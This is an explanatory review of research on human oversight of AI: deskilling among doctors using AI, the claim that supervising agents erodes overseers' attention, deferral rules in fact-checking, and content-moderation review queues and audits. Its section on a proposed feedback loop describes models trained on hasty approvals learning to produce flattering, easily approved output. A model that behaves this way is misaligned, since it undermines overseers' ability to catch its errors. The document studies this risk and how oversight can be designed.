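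Budzyń and colleagues also suggested that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison group have often used AI before and may do worse without it. A study of US veterans' hospitals largely avoids this problem. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, 42 facilities chosen at random received the software and 97 did not. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where doctors had the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% where they did not. The benefit seems real, at least in those hospitals. The study did not test how the doctors with AI would have done without it, and its first author, Jason Dominitz, considers the question of skill loss unsettled.

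Trainees who rely on AI might never acquire the skill in the first place. The evidence is thin but not discouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of only six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five randomised trials, identifies how doctors perform without AI after training as the priority for research.

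### The argument about AI agents

A doctor who uses detection software still performs the whole examination, but someone who oversees an AI agent may not do the underlying task at all, and so could lose practice faster. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this is already happening: "oversight degrades the overseer". Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Samir Passi works at the research institute Data & Society. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and reports no experiment.

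The argument is that an agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can read them, and keeps interrupting that person's own work to ask for permission. People respond by paying less attention and taking shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues, whom Mitchell and colleagues cite, found that experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The agent also does the work that used to keep people in practice, so their knowledge of the task fades, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. This makes them worse at noticing the agent's mistakes.

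The early steps rest on studies and self-reports of people working with AI. The claim that abilities decline over time has weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. That finding covers only the time they were using the model, so it doesn't show that they were worse at writing or judging essays afterwards. The colonoscopy studies test the claim more directly, because they measure how doctors perform without the tool, but their results conflict. Mitchell and colleagues report no study that measured overseers' catch rates before and after months of supervising agents.

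### The proposed feedback loop

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the decline could reinforce itself. A tired overseer approves an agent's plan without reading it properly. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it to train the next version of the model. Training then favours output that is easily approved, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are quick to skim. Overseers check this output even less carefully, so careless approvals increase. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the training rewards approval when the aim is correct work.

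Evidence supports parts of the loop. Developers train models on human ratings. Studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite found that people prefer models that flatter them, and that users gave good ratings to conversations in which their own beliefs or actions had drifted from reality. Training on ratings can therefore reward flattery and other undesirable behavior.

The rest is conjecture, because Mitchell and colleagues do not show that careless approvals of agents' actions reach training in large enough numbers to matter, or that models change in response and make overseers worse. They call the loop "potential" and suggest looking for it by tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires. They also mention that developers are moving towards ratings produced by AI models, which they see as a further loss of human correction. But this shift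 might also weaken the loop, since fewer approvals from tired people would reach the training data directly.

### How well tested the remedies are

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 remedies and recommend using several together. The main ones include recording one's own view first, batch review, rotation and practice without AI. The researchers report no trial of any of these on people who oversee agents, so the best available evidence comes from medicine.

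One remedy is for the overseer to write down a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation cannot anchor their judgement. Budzyń and colleagues say in their reply to letters that behavioural research supports techniques that make people think before accepting a machine's answer, but that few studies have tested them on outcomes that matter to patients. The safety net in Germany's PRAIM study worked similarly, since the alert appeared only after the radiologist had judged a scan to be clear. But PRAIM did not compare this with showing the alert from the start, so it can't show that the order made a difference. With agents, the remedy could also reduce the amount of work saved, because a person who works out a plan before reading the agent's has already done part of the job.

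In batch review, the agent completes a logical unit of work, and the person then reviews all the changes together. The reviewer is interrupted less often and can see how related actions fit together. Mitchell and colleagues give no figures for whether reviewers catch more errors this way. Like any review of finished work, batch review is suitable only for actions that can be undone.

**Rotation** means that people switch between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. The Polish and Japanese centres were in effect already doing the second. In Poland, detection without AI fell even though about 47% of colonoscopies in the second period were done without it. In Japan, detection without AI did not fall. Neither study included doctors who used AI all the time, so neither can show whether alternating protected anyone. If the Polish fall was a true loss of skill, doing nearly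 half the work without AI was not enough to prevent it.

Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend that doctors practice without AI, either in routine work or in a simulator, and that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately. Going by the figures from the veterans' hospitals, doctors practicing in routine work would miss adenomas in roughly five more patients for every 100 colonoscopies they did with the software off. Practicing in a simulator avoids this risk to patients, but the skill may not carry over fully to real colonoscopies. A trial could randomly assign doctors to use AI all the time or to have regular practice without it, and then test both groups without AI.

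### Whether people will adapt and better tools will be enough

One objection to Mitchell and colleagues is that people will get used to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect people to find it harder to adapt, but it doesn't show that they will fail. Mitchell and colleagues also point to the growing number of people who report trouble staying attentive, but we would expect such reports early on whether or not the trouble lasts. Finally, they argue, plausibly, that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up, but they give no measurement of how fast people adapt.

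The Norwegian and Japanese results give the objection some support, since doctors there showed no clear decline over longer periods than the Polish study covered. But people can also adapt badly. The programmers who stopped checking code that had passed its tests had adapted to their agents, which saved time but probably let more errors through.

The other objection is that better explanations, logs and displays will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their remedies are tools. But they argue that people rarely read explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that a convincing one can increase misplaced trust. They add that no display can make up for an exhausting shift or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. These arguments are persuasive about tools that give people more to read. They are weaker against automatic tests that block a faulty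 action without anyone's attention, because those tests would work just as well if the reviewer's skill declined.

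## Fact-checking: automating confident answers and sending doubtful ones to people

In the MASAI trial, a software score determined whether one radiologist or two read a scan. Under full deferral, nobody would review the cases the system is sure about. To decide which cases to send to people, an organisation needs to know how accurate people are on the doubtful ones and how seeing the system's opinion affects them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured both in an experiment where 3,501 people judged whether statements were true or false. An August 2026 revision of the paper estimates how a much stronger AI model would change the results.

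### The theory of deferral

Early research on this problem let a classifier decline a case at a fixed price, regardless of who dealt with it next. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer", in which the system also takes account of the mistakes that the person would make. Suppose that every error costs 1 and every deferral costs c, in the same units. The system should pass on a case when:

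P(system wrong) > P(person wrong) + c

Both probabilities refer to the case at hand. If the system has a 60% chance of being right and a person has a 55% chance, the system should keep the case. If the person has an 80% chance, the system should defer as long as the penalty for deferring is less than 0.2.

Developers estimate the person's error rate from past cases with known answers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes two ways to build such a system. Developers can train the predictor and the deferral rule together, which lets the predictor specialise in the cases it will keep. They can also take a finished predictor and train only the deferral rule, which suits a company that buys its AI from someone else. Much of the mathematics deals with the jump in the training penalty when a case moves from the system to the person. Ordinary training methods handle such jumps badly,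 so researchers look for smoother formulas that lead to the same best rule. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) surveys extensions to several experts, limited workloads and conditions that change over time.

According to Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, a weakness of this research is that it treats the person's way of deciding as fixed. Reviewers may approach cases differently if they know the system has already removed the easy ones, and they may put in less work if they see the system's opinion.

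### When to automate a case

Agarwal and colleagues deal with this by measuring people's accuracy after they have seen the AI's opinion. In their notation, x is the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true, so 80% of the statements with x = 0.8 are true. V(x) is the chance that a person who has seen x classifies the statement correctly.

If nobody reviews a statement, the system answers "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below. It is then right with probability x or 1−x, whichever is larger. The system should therefore decide alone when:

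max{x, 1−x} > V(x)

When the AI's confidence score is x = 0.5, it would get 500 of 1,000 statements right. People who saw that score were right 62% of the time, so they would get 620 right, and the system should send these statements to people. At x = 0.81, the AI alone would get 810 of 1,000 right and people would get about 790, so sending these statements to people would take many hours of work and add about 20 errors.

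People with perfect judgement would never do worse than the AI, because they could copy its answer whenever they had nothing better to go on. For them, V(x) would be at least max{x, 1−x} for every x, and automation could save time but never improve accuracy. Automation can therefore improve accuracy only if people make poor use of the score.

The shape of V also determines how much to tell people. Suppose that half of a batch of statements have x = 0.24 and half have x = 0.81. People who see these scores are right about 73% and 79% of the time, an average of 76%. If they learn only that about 52% of the batch is true, their accuracy according to V is roughly 63%. Whenever V is convex (curves upwards), as it is here, showing the exact score is at least as good as blurring or hiding it. V might have a different shape in other settings. For example, if a precise score made people much lazier,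 a vaguer one could produce better decisions.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the designer arrived at it. A score of 70% should lead to the same accuracy whether the AI rated every statement in the group at 70%, or half of them at 50% and half at 90%. If so, one set of measurements is enough to predict the accuracy of any policy for showing, hiding or rounding the scores. Amin and colleagues object that the assumption typically fails when people and the AI rely on the same information. In this experiment, people's unaided judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones), so it was a fairly easy test of the method.

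### The experiment and its five policies

The 41,969 statements came from FEVEROUS, a database of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia pages and other annotators labelled as true or false. About 65% were true. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, rated each statement without internet access. The participants, American adults recruited online, earned 35 cents per correct answer plus a chance to win $20 that rose with their accuracy. They could search the web and learned the right answer after each statement.

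In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements, always with the AI's score on the screen. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI. But they did better than the AI when the score was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range.

Agarwal and colleagues used these results to choose five policies and predict the accuracy of each. On 30 August, they added the policies to their public research plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024). The second stage began in September, with 2,000 new participants who each judged eight statements under every policy, in random order.

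| Policy | Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, score shown | AI if x is below 0.33 or above 0.69, otherwise people | The exact score | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automation, score hidden | AI if x is below about 0.40 or above about 0.68, otherwise people | Only that 57% of the remaining statements are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| No automation, score shown | People | The exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
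| No automation, "stoplight" | People | One of three scores (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| No automation, score hidden | People | Only that 65% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The largest error was for people working without the score, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that the AI rates confidently are also slightly easier for people, a small violation of the method's assumption. The method still predicted much better than a standard deferral method, which treats people's accuracy as fixed. Based on the unaided results, the standard method would have predicted 61% and 74% accuracy on the low-scoring and high-scoring stoplight groups. V predicted 73% and 79%, and people achieved 73% and 78%.

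The best policy, which divided the work between the AI and people, was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone and 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide everything with the score in view. Showing people the score on the doubtful statements added only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain was small because a score near 50% contains little information and V is fairly flat over the range of statements that went to people.

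If a person has to make every decision, showing the score helps much more, raising accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. The three-value stoplight worked just as well as the exact number, so a designer in that position could use the simpler display.

The policies also required different amounts of work. People spent about 45 seconds per statement when they decided everything with the score in view. Automation reduced the average over all statements to about 20 seconds with the score shown and 16 with it hidden. These two policies were equally accurate, so hiding the score saved time without reducing accuracy, mainly because it automated more statements. Compared with the AI alone, the most accurate policy used roughly 21 minutes of human work for each additional correct answer. Whether that time is well spent depends on how serious an error is, as in the cost condition, and the experiment did not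 put a value on avoiding errors.

### Why people did worse than the AI they could copy

People gave the AI's score too little weight relative to their own judgement. In this experiment, that was mostly because they trusted themselves too much, rather than because they distrusted the AI. Of the statements that participants in the first stage rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and 16% of those they rated as certainly true were false.

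Overconfidence can lead to errors. Suppose that true and false statements are equally common. The AI puts the odds at 4 to 1 that a statement is true, while a person's own search gives odds of 3 to 1 that it is false. Weighed correctly, these combine to odds of 4 to 3 that the statement is true, or a 57% chance. In a simple model that Agarwal and colleagues fitted to their data, people behaved as if they raised the AI's odds to the power of 0.8 and their own to the power of 1.6, where the correct power is 1 for both. This reduces the AI's odds to about 3 to 1 and raises the person's to almost 6 to 1, so the person answers "false" and feels 66% sure.

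The team estimated that correcting the overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the slight underweighting of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. These estimates need stronger assumptions than the comparison of policies and were not in the registered plan. Professionals may differ from amateurs. The same model, fitted to radiologists in an earlier study, gave powers of 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for their own judgement, so their main error was giving the AI too little weight. Amateurs might therefore benefit from learning how often they are wrong, and radiologists from learning how often the AI is right, but the experiment tested neither kind of training.

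People also made less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement with a score of 100% than on one with a score of 50%. The lower effort had only a small effect on the quality of what they found, so it explains much less of the result than overconfidence does.

A designer might try to offset the underweighting by exaggerating the scores, for instance by displaying 100% whenever the true figure is 75% or more. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that accuracy would be 74.7% if people took these scores at face value, nearly as good as automation. Once people learned what the displayed scores meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly worse than if they were shown the true scores.

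A formula can also combine the person's own estimate with the AI's. The best such formula reached 75.3%, against 74.9% for simple automation, so combining them added almost nothing. Combining estimates may help more in medicine. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of doctors and AI models beat doctors alone and AI models alone, because doctors and AI made different errors. That approach needs at least one doctor for every case, so it improves accuracy without saving labour.

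### What a stronger AI leaves for people to do

GPT-4o is now an old model. Because V describes people and not the AI, Agarwal and colleagues could combine it with a newer model's scores to calculate the best policy without another experiment. They did this for 5,000 of the statements, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access.

Sol alone classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. Under the best policy, it would still pass 13.9% of them to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o. Accuracy would rise by only 0.4 points, to 86.7% (the gain is calculated before rounding), compared with 2.3 points for GPT-4o. People would add one correct answer for roughly every 35 statements they checked, compared with one in 20 with GPT-4o. Most of the statements Sol would pass to people were near the edge of the doubtful range, where people are barely better than the AI.

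If people saw Sol's score on every statement and made the final decision, predicted accuracy would be 83.0%, which is 3.4 points lower than Sol alone. In this calculation, the same arrangement with GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o alone.

Even 0.4 points may overstate the gain, because the calculation assumes that people would do as well on statements where Sol has low confidence as they did on those where GPT-4o had low confidence. Part of people's advantage in the experiment probably came from being able to search the web, which GPT-4o could not do. If Sol still has low confidence in a statement after searching the web, a person with the same search engine will probably find it hard to judge too.

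Errors in the database also make the results harder to interpret. When the team examined 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes, 12 had wrong or ambiguous labels. If that proportion held throughout, Sol would be wrong on about 5% of statements rather than 14%, although 20 is a small sample. Wrong labels also make a good model's calibrated scores less certain than they should be, so more statements go to people. To find out how useful people still are, researchers would need cleaner labels and a new group of participants working with the newer model.

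### How often people and AI beat the better of the two

The fact-checking results fit a wider pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in performance in standard deviations, using Hedges' g (0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

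The result depended strongly on which of the two was better to begin with. When people were better alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better alone, adding a person made things worse (g = −0.54). Two tasks from a single study that Vaccaro and colleagues cite show the contrast. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
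| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, human checks are least reliable where the AI most outperforms people, which is also where people gain most from following it.

These averages provide little evidence about deferral, because in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision on every case after seeing the AI's output. Agarwal and colleagues found this arrangement inferior to automation. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments it could be due to chance.

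The same team has since built a meta-analysis that AI agents update. Its October 2026 results, reported in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), cover 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Again, people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Experiments that divided the work had better results than the others. That supports deferral, but other differences between the experiments could explain the better results. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the team checked only 30 at each step.

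Amin and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for why advice sometimes makes people's decisions worse. In their mathematical model, people treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own even when both come from the same evidence, so they count that evidence twice. A doctor might read a test result, see an AI diagnosis that already reflects it, and become more confident than the result justifies. If little of the evidence overlaps, advice helps until the AI is good enough to decide alone. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes decisions worse, and only a stronger AI helps. With heavy overlap, the best option is always either the person alone or the AI alone. In all three cases, an AI that keeps improving eventually does better alone than as an adviser, unless people get better at using it.

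It is less clear whether people can learn to use it better. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right, and the typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases without practice. When the AI explained its answers and participants received feedback, people working with the AI tended to outperform the better of the person or the AI alone (g = 0.30), though the uncertainty was wide. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31). No experiment in the set deliberately varied feedback, so whether it caused this difference still needs testing. Participants in the fact-checking experiment remained overconfident despite receiving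 feedback on every statement, but they saw no explanations, and Berger and colleagues found no clear benefit from feedback alone.

### What to show people on the doubtful cases

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested deferral on a more realistic task, checking sentences written by the company's Gemini models. They had an AI system use the web to check each of 1,918 sentences 50 times, and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed on an answer. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and a majority vote of human raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

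The gain is about 30 more correct sentences. Achieving it took around 1,500 human ratings, at an average of five or six per sentence, or roughly 50 for each error corrected. Raters averaged 25 ratings an hour, so each correction took about two hours of work. The team chose the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so accuracy on new ones would probably be a little lower.

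Jain and colleagues then tried nine kinds of AI assistance on the doubtful sentences. Only one clearly helped. It showed raters the search results and relevant quotations without the AI's conclusion, and it raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly but worse on those it had misjudged, and the two effects cancelled out.

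This looks like the opposite of what Agarwal and colleagues found, since these raters trusted the AI too much rather than too little. The difference may come from what people saw, because a written argument for a verdict can persuade them even when the verdict is wrong, while a score of 50% gives them no answer to copy. Designers who send doubtful cases to people would do better to include the evidence than the AI's conclusion.

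Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with majority votes from raters who saw the evidence. Some of that improvement probably came from practice, because many raters had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, deferring to unassisted raters gave 90.3% accuracy, showing raters the evidence no longer helped, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An organisation would therefore need to retest its display as its reviewers gain experience.

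### Mistakes the AI makes with confidence

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) examined whether an AI's confidence is a good enough guide for deferring to people on tasks beyond fact-checking. They compared GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with more than 420 people recruited online, using 1,886 questions ranging from graduate-level science to detecting deception. On the questions used to test deferral, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%. The best deferral rule reached 69.3%.

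People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect choice of which questions to send to people could improve on the AI's accuracy by only that much. Sending people the questions on which the AI was least confident achieved less than a twentieth of that gain, mainly because the AI was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the three sets of questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

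A human check might be most useful on those questions. In one set, about conversations with an AI that might have a hidden agenda, people did about as well as the model (83% against 82%) but made different mistakes, because they detected social manipulation while the model detected technical threats. Xu and colleagues set separate confidence thresholds for different groups of questions, but they used the same thresholds for all three deception sets, and no rule took account of the kind of threat. A rule that did might make use of the different strengths of people and the model.

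The study was far too small to establish whether a gain of 0.4 points is real, and the participants were not experts. Specialists would probably have been more useful, especially on graduate-level science questions. The result is still a reason not to assume that deferral will work as well on other tasks as it did in fact-checking.

### Conditions that made fact-checking easier

Agarwal and colleagues could estimate V because every statement had a label. Many organisations learn the right answer late or never, and some learn it only for the cases that people reviewed. They can plant cases with known answers in the workload, but they also have to check that the AI's scores are still calibrated when the material changes.

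The experiment counted all errors equally. Suppose instead that accepting a false statement does five times as much damage as rejecting a true one. At x = 0.81, the expected damage is 0.19 × 5 = 0.95 for answering "true" and 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 for answering "false". The system should therefore reject the statement even though it is probably true, and would need to be more than 83% sure before accepting one. The method can account for unequal damage, but the designer has to measure how often people make each kind of error, because a single accuracy figure is no longer enough.

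The method also treats the statements as independent. On a real platform, one false claim may appear in thousands of posts, and the AI would repeat a confident mistake in all of them. Reviewing one copy could be worth far more than V indicates, because the correction would apply to the rest. Reviewers also have limited time, so sending them one more case can mean leaving another unread.

Finally, the statements were politically neutral sentences based on Wikipedia, and nobody was trying to fool the system. Someone spreading false claims could reword them until the AI rated them as almost certainly true, and under the automation rule no person would then see them. Sending people a random sample of the confident cases would give an organisation some chance of noticing, but none of these experiments measured how large that sample would have to be.

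## Content moderation: sharing limited reviewers among many decisions

The fact-checking studies considered one statement at a time and examined whether a person was more likely than the system to judge it correctly. On a social media platform, posts also compete for the same reviewers, so sending one post to a person delays the review of another. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite figures from Facebook for 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month for each reviewer.

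TikTok publishes figures on its moderation under the EU's Digital Services Act. In the first half of 2026, it removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, and automated systems took down 94.1% of them without human review, according to Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*. People were involved in about 6 million removals. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. These figures don't show how many posts the moderators reviewed and left up.

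### A queue in which each review delays another

In Lykouris and Weng's model, time is divided into short periods, and at most one new post arrives in each. Software can detect the post's type (features such as its wording, or whether it is a video) but not whether the post is harmful. It immediately keeps the post up or takes it down, which is the classification decision, and decides whether to admit it to the reviewers' queue. Whenever a reviewer is free, the software selects the next post from the queue. The reviewer learns how harmful the post is and reverses the software's decision if it was wrong.

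A mistake does more harm the longer it lasts. Each post has a lifetime ℓ, the number of periods in which people would view it. Let r be the expected loss per period when the software makes its best guess, either from leaving up a harmful post or from removing a harmless one. If nobody reviews the post, the expected loss is r·ℓ. If a reviewer reaches it after d periods, where d < ℓ, the expected loss is r·d.

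The value of r depends on how serious a mistake is as well as how likely it is. Suppose posts of one type are harmful half the time, but either mistake causes a loss of only 0.1 per minute, so r is 0.05. Posts of another type are harmless 90% of the time and worth 1 per minute to their audience, while the other 10% do damage of 5 per minute. Removing them all would lose 0.9 per minute on average and keeping them loses 0.5, so the software keeps them and r is 0.5. A rule that sends reviewers the posts whose chance of being harmful is closest to 50% would pick the first type, although reviewing the second prevents ten times as much loss.

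Lykouris and Weng's algorithm, BACID, admits a post to the queue only if:

β·r·ℓ ≥ Q

Here Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, used as an estimate of the delay one more post would cause. The left side is the loss that a review could prevent, scaled by a factor β. With a larger β, fewer posts go unreviewed but admitted posts wait longer. Lykouris and Weng set β to 1/√(K·ℓmax), where K is the number of types and ℓmax the longest lifetime. Reviewers then take the oldest post from the type whose queue is longest after adjusting for how quickly they can review each type.

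### How a fixed threshold overloads the queue

Suppose one post arrives every minute, and the only reviewer takes an average of two minutes per post. Each post has a 50% chance of being harmful and is viewed for 100 minutes. Leaving a harmful post up or removing a harmless one causes a loss of 1 per minute. Then r is 0.5, and the average loss from an unreviewed post is 50.

A fixed threshold that sends every post with a 30% to 70% probability of harm to human review admits all of these posts. The queue grows by one post every two minutes. After 100 minutes, 50 posts are waiting, and a new one will wait another 100 minutes, by which time nobody is viewing it. From then on, the reviewer is always busy but prevents no loss. The average loss is 50 per post, the same as with no reviewer.

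Under BACID, β is 0.1 in this example, so the software admits a post only when five or fewer are waiting. It admits about half the posts, and each waits about 12 minutes, for a loss of 6. The other half each result in a loss of 50, so the average loss is 28. Even if reviews took effect immediately, the average could not fall below 25, because the reviewer has time for only half the posts.

Always reviewing the newest post first would also solve this example. It works less well when posts differ, because the reviewer would see the latest posts rather than those where mistakes would do the most harm. A fixed threshold also does badly in quiet periods, because it leaves posts just outside the range unreviewed even when the reviewer is idle. BACID admits more of those posts as the queue shrinks.

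Lykouris and Weng compare BACID with an idealised plan based on full knowledge of arrivals and staffing. They prove that BACID's extra loss per period grows no faster than the square root of the longest post lifetime, even when arrivals and staffing fluctuate. The extra loss grows in proportion to the lifetime when software works alone, when people review everything, or, in the worst case, under any fixed threshold. If posts stay in view 100 times as long, the limit on BACID's extra loss rises about tenfold, while the extra loss under the other policies can rise a hundredfold. They also show that no deterministic rule can do better than square-root growth in general.

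These results come from proofs and simulations that assume reviewers are always right. With a lower catch rate, fewer posts would be worth admitting.

Other researchers have tried different ways to relieve the queue. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) examines how misclassifying one job delays others, and designs a schedule that allows for such errors. Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, study how much effort a chatbot should put into a task when people must handle whatever it fails to resolve. Another option is to have reviewers assess only part of each case. In Tan, Sagan and colleagues' *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), a language model rated about 3,400 conference papers on ten aspects, and human ratings replaced some of the model's. With 20–30% of the human input, the method predicted final review scores about as well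 as full human review did.

### Errors among posts that nobody reviews

Reviewers' decisions also train the software, so the admission rule determines what it can learn. Lykouris and Weng give an example with text posts, half of them harmful, and videos, 95% of them harmful. The text posts stay in view 96 times as long, so their queue stays longer, and reviewers always work on the longer queue. They almost certainly never review a video. Without data on videos, the software treats them as neutral and leaves them all up.

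The remedy is a separate queue for learning. When the software can't yet tell whether a type of post is harmful on average, it puts one such post in this queue, and reviewers review it before anything else. The queue holds only one post at a time, and the total number of reviews it requires grows very slowly (with the logarithm of time), so these reviews take up a shrinking share of reviewers' work.

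This queue stops sampling a type once the software has a high-confidence estimate of its average. That is sensible in the model because the proportion of harmful posts within each type never changes. On a real platform it can change, especially as spammers adapt, so people need to keep checking some of the high-confidence decisions.

Reviewing more of the doubtful posts does not show how often the software is wrong on the posts it decides alone. Suppose software handles a million posts a day and passes 50,000 to people, who overturn 30% of its provisional decisions. The reviewers' queue could look the same whether the software is wrong on 0.1% of the other 950,000 posts, which would be 950 unseen errors a day, or on 3%, which would be 28,500.

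Complaints reveal some of these errors. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). But many people never complain, and users who lose a post have a stronger reason to do so than users who scroll past a harmful one. Reviewing a random sample of decisions can also find errors that no one reported.

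### How many confident decisions to check

Suppose a platform wants to be 95% sure that its software is wrong on fewer than 1% of the posts it decides alone. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen decisions would be 0.99ⁿ. The platform needs this chance to be 5% or less:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

To show that its software's error rate is below 1%, a platform has to check 299 decisions and find no errors. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need to check about 3,000, and for 0.01% about 30,000. These numbers barely depend on how many decisions the software makes, so a large platform can easily review that many. But one sample covers only the overall rate. Testing 20 languages separately at the 1% level would take about 6,000 reviews.

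Software that meets the limit can easily fail this test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance of finding no errors in 299 decisions is 22%. The platform can allow for one error by checking 473 decisions instead, but it has to choose that plan in advance. If it extends the sample whenever it finds an error, it no longer has 95% confidence in the result.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error in the sample. Errors there are rare, and radiologists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary screening, where cancers are also rare. Reviewers who missed 30% of the software's errors would have to check 427 decisions without finding an error.

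A useless filter can also have a low error rate. If only 0.1% of posts are harmful, software that never removes anything is wrong on 0.1% of posts and would pass the 299-post test about three times in four. Platforms therefore need to take separate samples of removed posts and posts left up, and compare how many harmful posts they missed with how many they caught.

### What the published accuracy figures cover

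TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions from July to December 2025 were "confirmed as correct", as quoted by Social Media Today. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* puts total removals at about 112 million, 93.8% of them automated. If the other 2.4% of automated removals were mistakes, TikTok wrongly removed about 2.5 million items in six months. The reliability of the 97.6% figure depends on how TikTok confirmed the decisions. Rechecking a random sample would measure accuracy, but counting every decision without a successful appeal as correct would overstate it.

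The total is about four times the 27.8 million removals that TikTok (2025) reported for the first half of that year. But the later figure includes comments for the first time, so the increase doesn't mean that moderation became four times as strict.

Meta instead reports wrongful removals as a share of all content posted. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts that share at less than 0.1% on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Meta removed less than 1% of all content for breaking its rules that quarter, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). If the actual figures were close to 0.1% and 1%, about one removal in ten was a mistake.

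These figures cover only content that the platforms removed, so they don't show what share of all rule-breaking content the platforms catch. Meta also estimates how common rule-breaking content is on its services, and plans to use AI to do so. That AI could miss the same posts as the enforcement software, so people would still have to check a sample.

### A release rule with a limit on errors

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, use the same kind of calculation as an audit, but to choose a rule rather than test one already in use. In their workflow, one AI model writes an answer and another scores it from 0 to 1. If the score is below a threshold, the first model revises its answer, up to a maximum number of rounds. The system releases the first answer to reach the threshold, without human review. If none does, it passes the task to an expert.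 The organisation wants to automate as many tasks as it can while keeping the error rate among released answers below a limit, such as 5%.

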